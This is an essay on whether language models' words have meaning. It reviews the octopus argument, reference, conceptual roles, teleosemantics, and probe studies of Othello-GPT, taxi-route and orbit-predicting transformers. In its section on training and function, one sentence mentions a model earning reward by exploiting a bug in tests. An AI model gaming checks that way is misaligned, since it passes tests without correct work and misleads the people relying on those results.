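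This shows that text does not logically determine what it means. But a language with the same text and different meanings would be very hard to construct. If "snow" meant coal, people would write that snow is black, unless "white" also meant black. If it did, what they wrote about milk, paper and teeth would change too, unless those words also had new meanings. A complete reinterpretation may still be logically possible, but finite evidence, including the evidence of the senses, always leaves alternatives open. The third premise is therefore true if it requires text to rule out every other interpretation. If it means that no learner could arrive at the right structure from text, nobody has proved it. A critic can still ask what would make that structure *about* snow, but this is a question for a theory of reference, and more information in the text would not answer it.

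### Whether the octopus lacks meaning or data

The octopus has heard only two people chatting. If they never discussed bears or weapons, we can explain its failure by what it hasn't heard, without appealing to meaning. A language model's corpus, by contrast, contains survival guides, hunting manuals and accounts of bear attacks. GPT-2, a model from 2019, answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear question, but current models give sensible advice.

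Bender and Koller anticipated the objection about data and replied that the quantity of text is irrelevant, because the octopus can listen for as long as it likes. They argued that people keep finding new things to say, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But they treat memorising as the only alternative to learning meaning. The sine networks for modular addition generalised far beyond their training data without memorising the answers. Also, listening to the same two people for longer is very different from reading what millions of people have written about the many things they do.

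When models pass the tests, a defender of the argument can reply either that the models were trained on more than form, so the argument doesn't apply to them, or that passing a test does not require meaning. The second reply is Searle's position, and on that view the octopus's failure with the bear is not evidence of a lack of meaning either. Bender and Koller partly take this position when they discuss machine translation. They write that if systems trained only on separate texts in two languages became as accurate as other translation systems, it would follow that accurate translation does not require understanding. Someone who reasons this way about every task no longer makes a testable prediction.

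If you put a coconut and a mango in front of the octopus, it could not tell which one A calls a coconut, even after reading more messages, because nothing has connected A's words with anything the octopus can see.

### Images, video and the results of running code

Bender and Koller allow that a system could learn meaning from data that connect language with something else, to the extent that those data reflect communicative intent. They describe a model trained on English text and a large collection of photographs, with nothing linking the two. It could not answer a question about how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Captions would provide the link. Many current models train on captioned images, so the second premise, that the system receives only expressions, is false for them.

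*How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) points out that definitions in Harnad's dictionary stop leading only to more unknown words once enough of the defining words are grounded in some other way. A system that had learned "horse" and "stripes" from images could learn "zebra" from a definition, without an image.

Video also shows how things move and change, but the viewer cannot interact with them. Bender and Koller cite a report that Dutch-speaking children who choose to watch German television do not learn German from it, and experiments in which toddlers learn an object's name when an adult is attending to it with them. They infer that we should not expect machines to learn meaning from form alone. This is good evidence about children but weak evidence about machines, which learn from more data than any child could get through.

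Code is the clearest case. Bender and Koller define the meaning of a Java program as the function that maps its inputs to its outputs. Running the program once gives one input and its output, which are part of that function rather than a description of it. A model trained on whether its own programs pass their tests is therefore learning from samples of meaning in Bender and Koller's sense, and the checker's verdict is a form of contact with what the programs represent. This reasoning doesn't extend to coconuts, because running a program about coconuts doesn't involve real coconuts.

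### Whether words need a speaker's intentions

Hattangadi and Schoubye argue that the outputs of language models have no meaning. They reason that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has the right intentions and beliefs, and that language models cannot plausibly have these.

Hattangadi and Schoubye support the first premise with an example of an ambiguous word. Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." The object is a cricket bat, and everyone else can see that and takes her to mean a cricket bat. Hattangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false. If so, her intention fixed what "bat" meant, even though the other reading was more natural for her listeners. They then argue more generally that any set of sounds or marks could belong to infinitely many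 possible languages, so something about the speaker has to settle which one she is using.

They do not require these attitudes to be conscious or elaborate. On their account, a speaker has implicit beliefs about something if she has internal units that correspond to its parts, and the properties of those units systematically match the properties of the parts. An implicit intention is a connection between an internal representation and behaviour.

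Their case for the second premise rests on how developers build language models. The program that cuts text into tokens selects strings by frequency, not meaning. "Bat" gets the same vector whether it refers to the animal or the sports equipment. Training rewards the model only for predicting tokens, and the model chooses each output token partly at random.

The point about vectors is true only where the text enters the network. A transformer's later layers revise each vector in context, so "bat" in a conversation about mammals ends up with a different vector from "bat" in a conversation about cricket. Hattangadi and Schoubye add that any set of vectors has many possible interpretations, but so does the activity of neurons. Their own standard for implicit attitudes requires internal units that match what they stand for and affect behaviour. Researchers can test whether a model has such units,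 but a description of the training procedure does not establish whether it does.

Some philosophers reply that a speaker can borrow a word's reference by deferring to a community, as when a student who has read only one false statement about the mathematician Peano still refers to Peano. Hattangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. They cite Saul Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. But this person intends to use the name differently, so the example shows only that a contrary intention can break the link to the emperor. It does not show that the link needs a supporting intention. Hattangadi and Schoubye also object to the suggestion that a name refers to the main cause of the information associated with it, on the grounds that millions of people share the name Muhammad and that most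 effects do not represent their causes.

Another reply is that a word's meaning is its conceptual role, the part it plays in inference. On this view, a system means *and* by "and" if it infers "A and B" from A together with B, and infers both A and B from "A and B". Hattangadi and Schoubye point out that an electronic AND gate has the same structure, with high and low voltages in place of true and false. They say that the pattern amounts to conjunction only if A and B stand for propositions, and that a model's outputs do not express any. But the second claim is the conclusion they are trying to defend. A supporter of conceptual roles would also say that sentences get their content from a whole network of inferences, which a single gate lacks.

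Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people gain knowledge from language models. Their explanation is that readers give the outputs an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker produced them. A reader could do the same with an ant's trail in the sand that happened to look like a sentence. If they are right, a proof written by a model has no meaning of its own, but a mathematician can still read it, check it and find it correct. Their argument therefore counts against the claim that models solve problems only if we add the premise that solving a problem requires grasping it.

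### Whether models bypass the grounding problem

Language models regularly produce true sentences, which an ant's trail would do only by accident. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, explain this by arguing that models circumvent the symbol grounding problem without solving it. People have already connected words to the world by perceiving things, handling them and holding one another responsible for what they say. Their text contains patterns that result from this, and models use those patterns. Models succeed where the corpus is accurate and consistent enough, but it is still the people writing and reading the text who connect it to the world.

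Floridi and colleagues represent this with a diagram of sets and relations. People can experience the world or read propositions about it. The model's route goes from a person's prompt to an output that a person interprets, without passing through experience. They argue that images, robot sensor readings and the results of running code do not change this, because they are only further representations for the model to process.

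The diagram does not prove this conclusion, because its only arrow for experience starts from people. The classification is also strained, because Floridi and colleagues define content as human-authored but include the results of software tools. When a program fails a test in a way that nobody foresaw, no person wrote that result. Sensor readings cannot be disqualified just for being processed signals, since a retina turns light into electrical signals, as a camera does. Floridi and colleagues appeal to people's richer experience, bodily engagement and social responsibility. Someone could reasonably require these for meaning, but that is a much stronger requirement than having data about something other than text.

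Rhee gives nearly the same causal account as Floridi and colleagues, from the world through human practice and text to the model. They differ mainly in what they call the result. Rhee calls it derivative reference, while Floridi and colleagues call it parasitic and deny that the model has any grounding of its own.

Under their standard for a good answer, a correct proof of an open conjecture could also count as a hallucination. They count an answer as sound if an idealised person could conclude everything in it from reliable human content, and as a hallucination otherwise, even if it is true. For example, they count it as a failure when a shopping company's support chatbot gives correct programming advice, because the company's support material contains none. If the idealised person can work out everything that follows from existing mathematics, a model's correct proof of the conjecture is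 sound, and bypassing the grounding problem places no limit on what models can prove. If the person can draw only the conclusions that experts have already reached, the same proof is a hallucination.

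## Three accounts on which language models could have meaning

Even if a model's internal vectors mirror how people use words, something else must make a vector about coconuts, for example. Philosophers have proposed three things that could do so: the relations among the model's concepts, the history of the words in its training corpus, and the function for which training selected its internal states. Each proposal relies on different facts about the model, so evidence for one may be irrelevant to another.

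Researchers were divided when this debate began. In a 2022 survey that van Duijn and colleagues cite, about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The result is now mainly of historical interest because models have changed greatly and many no longer learn from text alone.

### Relations among concepts

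Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, defend conceptual role semantics, the view that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. They point out that Bender and Koller's octopus argument assumes that words get their meaning from what they refer to. But "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful even though no such machine can exist, and people understand "aphid-sized accordion" the first time they hear it.

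The assumption has problems even with ordinary objects. A postage stamp could be made of glass, be just a barcode, or be larger than a house. Intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. Nobody considered all these possibilities when learning the word, yet people can recognise such things as stamps because they know the role a stamp plays, which is that someone buys it and attaches it to a letter so that the post will deliver it. The role also changes when related concepts change. Once credit cards became a form of payment, people immediately knew they could buy stamps with them.

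"Prime number", one of van Duijn and colleagues' examples, suits this account well. A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. Nobody has seen or touched one. People who grasp the concept know that 7 is prime and that 9 is not, because 9 is 3 × 3. They can infer that any prime above 2 is odd, and that 111 is not prime because it is 3 × 37. These are links between "prime" and words such as "divide", "odd" and "multiply", and text contains many of them. If a system handled these links correctly even for numbers that nobody had written about, it would be hard to say what it was missing about primes.

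Piantadosi and Hill argue that a model can learn such roles from text because people's concepts shaped the text, much as the tides shape a tide gauge's readings. They also cite a mathematical result that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with several changing quantities from a record of only one. For example, a pendulum's state consists of its position and velocity, but a record of its positions is enough to calculate its velocities. Another example they give is AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its training did not include zinc ions, yet it often arranges a protein correctly around the place where one belongs. These comparisons make it plausible that a model could recover conceptual roles from text, but whether a given model has done so is, as Piantadosi and Hill say, an empirical question.

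Colour words are a harder case. Part of the role of "orange" is that orange lies between red and yellow and is more like red than green, and text may record that. But orange also has a look, which text does not contain.

The main objection is that the same relations fit many different worlds. Suppose the hues are arranged in a circle, with similar ones next to each other, and each colour word is moved to the opposite hue, so that "red" names green and "orange" names blue. "Orange" still names a hue between those that "red" and "yellow" name, and all the other similarity relations on the circle still hold. The mathematician Max Newman made the point more generally in 1928. If we pair seven colour words with any seven objects, and call two objects "neighbours" whenever their words name neighbouring hues, the objects have the same structure as the colours. *The Vector Grounding Problem* concludes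 that something besides relations must connect at least part of a conceptual network to our world, though it allows that words like "and" and "or" may be exceptions, since their role in the network may be their whole meaning.

One reply is that words have too many other connections for such a swap to work, as with reading "snow" as coal. The most vivid yellow is lighter than the most vivid blue, so turning the circle would put "yellow" in the wrong place on the scale from light to dark. Søgaard points out that researchers have extracted bilingual dictionaries by matching the word vectors of two languages, without starting with any translations. This would not work if the relations within each language fitted many arrangements equally well. He also argues that Newman's objection does not apply to language models, because the measure of distance between their vectors is fixed in advance, so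 nobody can redefine it to produce a match. But a bilingual dictionary links one set of representations to another, not to the things they represent. Søgaard therefore distinguishes "weak" reference, to some representation of the world, from "strong" reference, to the world itself, and claims evidence only for the weak kind.

Another reply is that when relations leave several options open, choosing between them may take very little extra information. On the hue circle, one labelled sample leaves two possible arrangements, which are mirror images of each other. A second sample identifies the right one unless its hue is exactly opposite the first. A text-only model might therefore need only two labelled samples to link all its hue words to the right colours. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, so on their view such a model has a concept of orange, though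 a thinner one than people have. They compare the model to people who knew the word "water" before anyone discovered that water is H₂O.

The objection from multiple worlds matters least in mathematics. Advice on finding water has to be about water, but a proof does not have to be about one particular collection of objects. If some other collection stood in exactly the same relations as the whole numbers, every theorem about primes would be true of it too.

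Millière and Buckner list further problems, one of which is holism. If every link contributes to a concept's meaning, two mathematicians who disagree about a conjecture on primes mean different things by "prime", and so do not really disagree. A defender can say that similar roles are close enough for communication, but must then explain how similar they need to be. Ned Block, a leading proponent of conceptual roles, held that these roles must also connect sensory inputs with behaviour, and a text-only model has neither in any straightforward sense. It is also disputed whether the correlations a model learns are inferences or only resemble them.

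### The history of a word

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) look for meaning outside the model. They draw on externalism, the theory, developed by Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, that a word's reference can depend on facts its user does not know.

Their main example is Luke, the student who has read only one statement about Peano, which falsely credits Peano with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano. If his beliefs determined whom he was talking about, he would be saying something true about Gödel, because Gödel is the person who fits them. Instead, a chain of use connects Luke's word to Peano, running from Peano's own time, through other writers, to the sentence Luke read.

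Reference can also depend on experts. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and calls it a beech, we take the statement to be false, which means that the person's word "beech" refers to beeches. According to Putnam, this is because ordinary speakers defer to people who know about trees.

A language model trained on Luke's sentence might produce the same false claim. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the model's lack of experience with Peano would not prevent it from referring to him, since Luke has none either. The argument that form alone cannot teach meaning rests on treating a model's input as bare strings. But these strings have histories of use, which can determine what the words refer to even if the model has no access to them.

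This also changes the significance of Hattangadi and Schoubye's imaginary community, whose texts have the same statistics as ours but different meanings. Models trained on the two sets of texts could have identical parameters while their words referred to different things. An externalist can accept this, because Putnam made a similar claim about people. He imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets had the same beliefs about what they called "water" but were talking about different liquids.

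Mandelkern and Linzen end by imagining Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber where a text screen is his only contact with the outside. He gradually learns to hold ordinary conversations. They expect most people would say that his word "Peano" refers to Peano. If so, isolation from everything but text does not rule out reference. But Izzy has a human mind, so the example does not settle whether a model can belong to a linguistic community. Mandelkern and Linzen consider this the central question and leave it open.

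The main reason to doubt it is that joining a chain of use may require an intention, as it did in Kripke's original account. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that a speaker does not have to intend to refer to whoever fits her beliefs, because Luke refers to someone who doesn't fit his. She may need to intend to use the word as her community does, but requiring an explicit thought about the community would exclude small children, who can refer to things. That leaves an implicit intention to conform, and Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to know whether models have one.

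Other philosophers have tried to remove the requirement. Millière and Buckner describe a proposal by Koch that a model's design can replace the intention. Kripke required the intention to keep later uses of a name in line with earlier ones, and developers build models to reproduce past patterns of use. The proposal fits Kripke's example of an aardvark called Napoleon, whose owner breaks the chain by departing from earlier use of the name. Pepp goes further and argues that mechanical repetition is enough to borrow a reference, since people sometimes refer to things involuntarily.

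Neither proposal easily explains new names. Models can name things that had no name, such as the parts of a picture they have just drawn with text characters, and no earlier chain of use leads to those parts. Lederman and Mahowald, who raised this problem, suggest that a model has the relevant intentions if attributing them to it best explains its behaviour. New discoveries often need new names too, though in mathematics a definition in established terms can usually fix what a new name refers to.

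Søgaard objects that being at the end of a causal chain is too easy a condition for reference. A badly trained model might learn only that capital letters often follow full stops, and its outputs would still have the same causal connection to its corpus. Mandelkern and Linzen can answer that they are asking only whether words refer, not how much the system knows, and that Luke can refer to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. This is a fair answer, but it implies that reference requires very little. Someone who thinks that solving a problem requires grasping it could accept that a model's words refer and still deny that the model grasps anything.

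### What training selected

Another approach, teleosemantics, bases meaning on function. *Teleosemantics* gives the example of monkeys that run up trees when they hear a leopard alarm, look up at an eagle alarm and look down at a snake alarm. Each call represents the circumstance in which the response it prompts would help the monkeys survive. A theory based only on information would have trouble explaining mistakes, since smoke carries information about fire but smoke without fire is not an error. Teleosemantics can count a leopard alarm with no leopard around as an error, because the call's function is to get the monkeys into the trees when there is one.

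*The Vector Grounding Problem* applies this approach to language models. A model's internal state is about something if it carries information about that thing and if a history of learning or selection has given it the function of carrying that information. The information can be indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have learned about it from others, and a model's corpus contains much testimony of this kind.

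Function is harder to establish. During pretraining, a prediction is correct if it matches the next token, whatever the facts are. If a web page gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, "Sydney" is the correct prediction. Later, when people rate the model's answers for truthfulness, "Canberra" earns the higher reward because Canberra is the capital. *The Vector Grounding Problem* argues that this later training gives the model the function of producing true statements, so that a false statement counts as a misrepresentation and not just as an unlikely string.

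On this account, CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions, does not qualify, because nothing in its training held it to a standard of truth about the world. In SayCan, a language model splits a request like "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. The robot's body does not help the language model qualify, because the success or failure of the robot's actions never changes the model. A simulated agent from 2020 does qualify, at least for its virtual world. It was given the names of unfamiliar objects, as in "This is a dax", and then earned rewards for picking up the object it was told to. *The Vector Grounding Problem* also suggests, more tentatively, that a model could acquire such functions from examples in a prompt or from pretraining on records of board games.

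*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, objects that neither pretraining nor fine-tuning selects for tracking the world. It argues that a pretrained model's internal states represent which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs, as people express them in texts and ratings. If every rater believed the false claim that goldfish forget everything after three seconds, fine-tuning would reward that claim and discourage the true one.

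Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, similarly argues that models get their connection to the world from human raters. He adds that teleosemantics became credible by explaining animals that evolved to feed and flee, and that it loses its explanatory force when systems are selected for good language. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) points out that people can freely alter the corpus and the ratings, so nothing guarantees that a model keeps representing the world.

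A defender can reply that selection in animals is also indirect. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, which are usually, but not always, flies. Raters' beliefs might likewise be an imperfect guide to the facts. *The Vector Grounding Problem* notes that animals can misrepresent systematically, as when prey flee from predators that aren't there. But this reply does not fully answer the objection where human ratings are the only source of reward, because a frog that kept catching things it couldn't eat would starve, whereas a model that repeats its raters' mistakes isn't penalized in training.

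The objection is much weaker when a program checks the answers, because the verdict does not depend on what raters believe. Training on such tasks can select for states that track the behaviour of programs or the results of calculations, though not for states that track goldfish. But if a model earns its rewards by exploiting a bug in the tests, training has selected for passing those tests rather than for writing correct code.

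Researchers also disagree about how much feedback changes a model. Schüle (2024) argues in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* that feedback mainly controls the outputs and leaves the core semantic abilities largely as they were, since earlier GPT models had similar abilities without it. Søgaard imagines a pretrained model that already does so well that feedback leaves every parameter unchanged. The models before and after feedback would be identical, yet if reference required feedback, only the later one would refer to anything. Søgaard thinks this is absurd, particularly since developers constantly copy models, and copies of the two would differ in whether they refer.

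Defenders of teleosemantics can accept the result, just as two physically identical banknotes can differ in value because only one came from the mint. But the two models would write the same proofs, so if solving a problem required this kind of meaning, only one of them would have solved it. It is more reasonable to conclude that problem-solving does not require such meaning. The same applies to meaning that comes from a word's causal history. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* reaches a related conclusion, that a system can be competent about the world without internal states directed at it, at least when that competence is understanding.

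### Where the disagreements lie

Søgaard's map of the debate consists of five positions:

- Language models have no semantics at all, as Searle and Bender and Koller hold.
- They have semantics only in the form of relations among expressions. Søgaard places Piantadosi and Hill here.
- They also have reference, because their internal structure matches the structure of the world.
- They also have reference, but because they belong to chains of communication, as Mandelkern and Linzen suggest.
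- Only chatbots trained on feedback have reference, which is how Søgaard reads *The Vector Grounding Problem*.

Søgaard suspects that the first two positions differ less than they seem to. Both sides can agree that a model infers "she bought a vehicle" from "she bought a car", and disagree only about whether to call this semantic. The dispute over whether internal structure supports reference is more substantial, and researchers can investigate it by examining models. They cannot determine this way whether a model's history gives its words reference, because identical models can have different histories.

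Søgaard defends a sixth position, that both internal structure and external history contribute. He suggests that structure fixes the reference of colour words and that communicative chains fix that of proper names. This seems sensible, since an account that works for "prime number" need not work for "Peano". In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) also avoid relying on a single theory. They argue that language models meet the main conditions philosophers have set for representation, including carrying information, having the right structure and arising from selection.

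The table applies the three accounts to a text-only model, the same model after reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, and a model that controls a robot. Some entries extend the accounts to cases their proponents did not discuss.

| Account | Text-only model | After reinforcement on checkable tasks | Model that controls a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual role | Has meaning to the extent that its concepts are related in the right way. Mathematical words do best, and words for looks and feelings are thinner. | Has richer meaning if training improves the relations among its concepts. | Has richer meaning if perception and action become part of its concepts' roles. |
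| Causal history | Its words refer if it belongs to a linguistic community, or if repetition is enough. | The same, because training on tasks does not change where the words came from. | The same for inherited words. It might also start new chains by naming things it detects. |
| Function and selection | Probably has no reference to the world, except perhaps in narrow cases such as board games. | Its states can be about what the checks measure, such as the behaviour of programs. | Its states can be about physical objects if training depended on whether its actions succeeded. Having a body is not enough. |

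## Tests of whether a model's internal states track the world

If meaning is based on conceptual roles or on function, whether a model learns meaning depends partly on what happens inside it. Researchers have mostly looked for the relevant internal structure using small artificial worlds, such as a board game or a street map, where they know every fact and can check a network's internal activity against those facts.

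### Probes and interventions

A probe reads a fact, such as whether a square on a board is empty, from a vector in one of a transformer's layers. To train a probe, researchers run the transformer on many games, save its vectors and label each with the true state of the board. They fit the probe to some of these examples and test it on the rest, without changing the transformer. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the vector's numbers for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest sum. A nonlinear probe is a small neural network, so it can detect more complicated patterns.

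If a probe works on new examples, the vectors contain the information, but the network may not use it. Tyre wear carries information about how far a car has travelled, but it doesn't change how the engine runs. A powerful probe may also compute much of the answer itself. A list of moves determines the board, so a probe could in principle work out the board from vectors that only record the moves. Researchers therefore also train probes on an untrained network and see how much worse they do.

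An intervention tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers change the vector so that the probe reads a different fact from it, then let the rest of the network run. If the network uses that information, its output should change to match the new fact. Researchers look for this specific change because any large disturbance might change the output.

### The Othello experiment

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so a list of moves does not directly show the colour of each disc.

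Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of moves, with an arbitrary symbol for each of the 60 squares where a player can move. Nothing in the input showed which squares were neighbours, what the rules were, or even that there was a board. On new games, the network's first choice of move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which showed that the network had not simply memorised games.

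Nonlinear probes could read the board from the network's vectors. At the best layer they misclassified about 1.7% of squares, while similar probes on an untrained network misclassified about 26%. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%, so Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was not linear.

Li and colleagues then adjusted the network's vectors until the probe classified one disc as a different colour. They had to repeat the edit in later layers, which otherwise partly restored the original colour. Changing a disc's colour can change which moves are legal. Suppose a row contains one of the player's own discs, then an opponent's disc, then an empty square. The player can move to the empty square because this traps the opponent's disc. If the middle disc belonged to the player, the move would be illegal unless it trapped a disc in another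 direction.

After the edit, the network's preferred moves were nearly always the legal ones on the altered board. Over 1,000 test positions, it averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both illegal moves it favoured and legal moves it missed. Its original predictions averaged 2.68 errors when judged against the altered board. In another 1,000 tests, the edits produced boards that no legal game can reach, and the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. The network therefore uses its internal board, and does so correctly even for positions that could not have occurred in its training data.

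Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network represents the board linearly after all. They trained linear probes to classify discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, instead of black or white. These probes reached 99.6% accuracy, compared with about 75% for black and white. To see why the labels matter, let one number be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let a second be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc is black exactly when the product of the two numbers is +1. A weighted sum cannot compute this product, so a linear probe for black and white fails even if the network represents both numbers perfectly. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the information.

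With the new coding, Nanda and colleagues could change a disc's owner by adding a single vector in each layer. This reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10, about as well as Li and colleagues' more complicated edits did.

A later reanalysis, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), compares the probes with a stricter baseline than an untrained network. The baseline uses the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour, so a probe can beat it only if the network's vectors contain information about captures. The paper concludes that the case for an internal board is strongest with the mine-and-yours coding.

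### One board, many local rules

Researchers who analyzed Othello-GPT in 2024 concluded that it probably works out the state of the board with a large collection of local rules, a "bag of heuristics". It cannot update the board after every move, as a person can, because it has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves.

For example, one unit in the network responds when the opponent has just played on A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It shifts the recorded state of B4, C4 and D4 towards "opponent's". This is correct if the move has trapped discs on B4 and C4 against an opponent's disc on D4. But the unit checks only that B4 and C4 are occupied, so it sometimes responds when nothing has been trapped there, and later layers have to correct the mistake. The rule also applies only to that part of the board, whereas a short computer program would state the rule for captures once and apply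 it everywhere. The researchers could not rule out that the network also contains a more general procedure.

The internal board does not explain every prediction either. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often identified all the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it finished computing the board. Simpler clues may be enough to identify the moves when few squares are empty. But editing the internal board late in the game still changed the predicted moves, with an average of only 0.112 errors.

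These findings are about how the network computes the state of the board, so they do not undermine the evidence that it represents the board internally. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the network as first updating its representation of the board and then using it to find legal moves. But the local rules do affect generalisation, because the network needs enough examples to learn each one. A single rule for captures would also work in parts of the board that were rare in training.

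Ordinary language models also contain information about how the world is arranged. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) used linear probes to read the locations of places and the dates of events from the internal activity of Llama 2. Such maps need not track the real world, however. Louwerse and Benesh (2012) reported that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth, so a probe might also recover a map of a place that doesn't exist.

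### Taxi routes through Manhattan

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that a transformer could give excellent directions and still fail tests of whether it had learned the map. The researchers trained transformers on routes between points in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One transformer learned from shortest routes, a second from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks.

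By the usual measures, all three did very well. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal. For new pairs of starting points and destinations, 96% to 99% of their complete routes could be driven, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest available. Probes could also read the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time.

But predicting one legal step at a time can require very little knowledge. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 that has seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs. A player who ignores the board and picks columns at random will nearly always make a legal move, because the columns take so long to fill. Only a longer sequence of moves will reveal that the player isn't keeping track of the board.

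They therefore tested longer continuations. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations are possible after both. The network trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 out of 1 for respecting this rule, and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50. If two routes lead to different intersections, some continuations should be possible after only one of them. The shortest-route network recognised 20% of these continuations, while the random-walk network recognised nearly all of them.

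The researchers also reconstructed the street map that each network's routes implied. Even the random-walk network's map included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. When they instead added random mistakes to correct routes, at the same rate as the network's mistakes, the map was much closer to the real one.

Finally, they introduced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one. The table gives the percentage of routes that were still valid.

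| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

A single forced wrong turn could take the shortest-route network somewhere no sensible route would go, and it had been trained only on sensible routes. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello. The network trained on random games did well on their tests, but one trained on championship games did badly. Expert games and efficient routes cover only part of what the rules allow, so a network can learn to predict them without learning the rest.

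### What was inside the taxi networks

Vafa and colleagues inferred the random-walk network's map from its behaviour. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the network's internal activity and found a nearly complete map. They could identify the current intersection at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections. Given an intersection and a legal move, a probe could identify the next intersection in 89.2% of cases.

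To test whether the network used this map, the researchers "teleported" the taxi by subtracting the vector for its actual intersection and adding the vector for an intersection one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 tests, the network then chose the move that would reach the destination from the new intersection. It never did so without the edit, and did so only 8% of the time when they used vectors for random intersections.

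The network made mistakes mainly because it misidentified the taxi's current location. It stores thousands of intersections in a space with far fewer dimensions, so their vectors overlap. If the signal for the current intersection is weak, the signal for another can exceed it, and the network may output a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's actual location. This happened most often in situations that were rare in training, such as when the taxi was far from its destination after many moves. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success with detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. The network therefore had a good internal map, and the strange reconstructed map came largely from errors in locating the taxi on it.

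They found the opposite for the networks trained on shortest routes, where they could identify the current intersection at least 90% of the time for only 12.7% and 17.1% of the intersections. These networks did have an internal compass that indicated the direction of the destination and affected their choices. So Vafa and colleagues' conclusion holds for the network that was best at finding shortest routes, but not for the one whose reconstructed map they displayed.

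### Planetary orbits and the inductive bias probe

In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained these orbits with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. The law gives the force between two bodies as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would learn anything like Newton's mechanics. They trained it on 10 million simulated sequences, each from a different solar system. Its predictions for new systems were almost perfect (R² above 0.9999).

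They then used what they call an inductive bias probe. Unlike an ordinary probe, it does not read the network's internal activity. It examines how the network generalises from a few examples of a new task, as follows:

1. Choose a possible world model, which assigns a state to every input. In Othello, the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting board.
2. Invent a small data set in which the output depends only on the state. For example, give each board a random label of 0 or 1, and give the same label to all move lists that lead to that board.
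3. Train a copy of the network on this data set and record its predictions for new inputs.
4. Repeat this with many invented data sets. Vafa and colleagues used 100, with 100 examples in each.
5. Check whether inputs with the same state usually get the same prediction, and whether inputs with different states often get different ones.

The test measures whether the network bases its predictions on the board. It does not measure accuracy, because a board missing from the invented data has no correct label. Both comparisons in the last step are necessary, because a network that always predicted 1 would score perfectly on the first.

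On Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for distinguishing different ones, where 1 is perfect. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not helped, partly because the trained network tended to give the same label to different boards that allowed the same moves. But training did help with real questions about the board. After further training to tell which colour had more discs, the network was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started untrained. It had evidently learned something useful about the board, even though it did not rely on the board when it learned arbitrary labels.

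For orbits, the state consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. States can be more or less similar, so Vafa and colleagues compared the network with a model that was given the true state. The network often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

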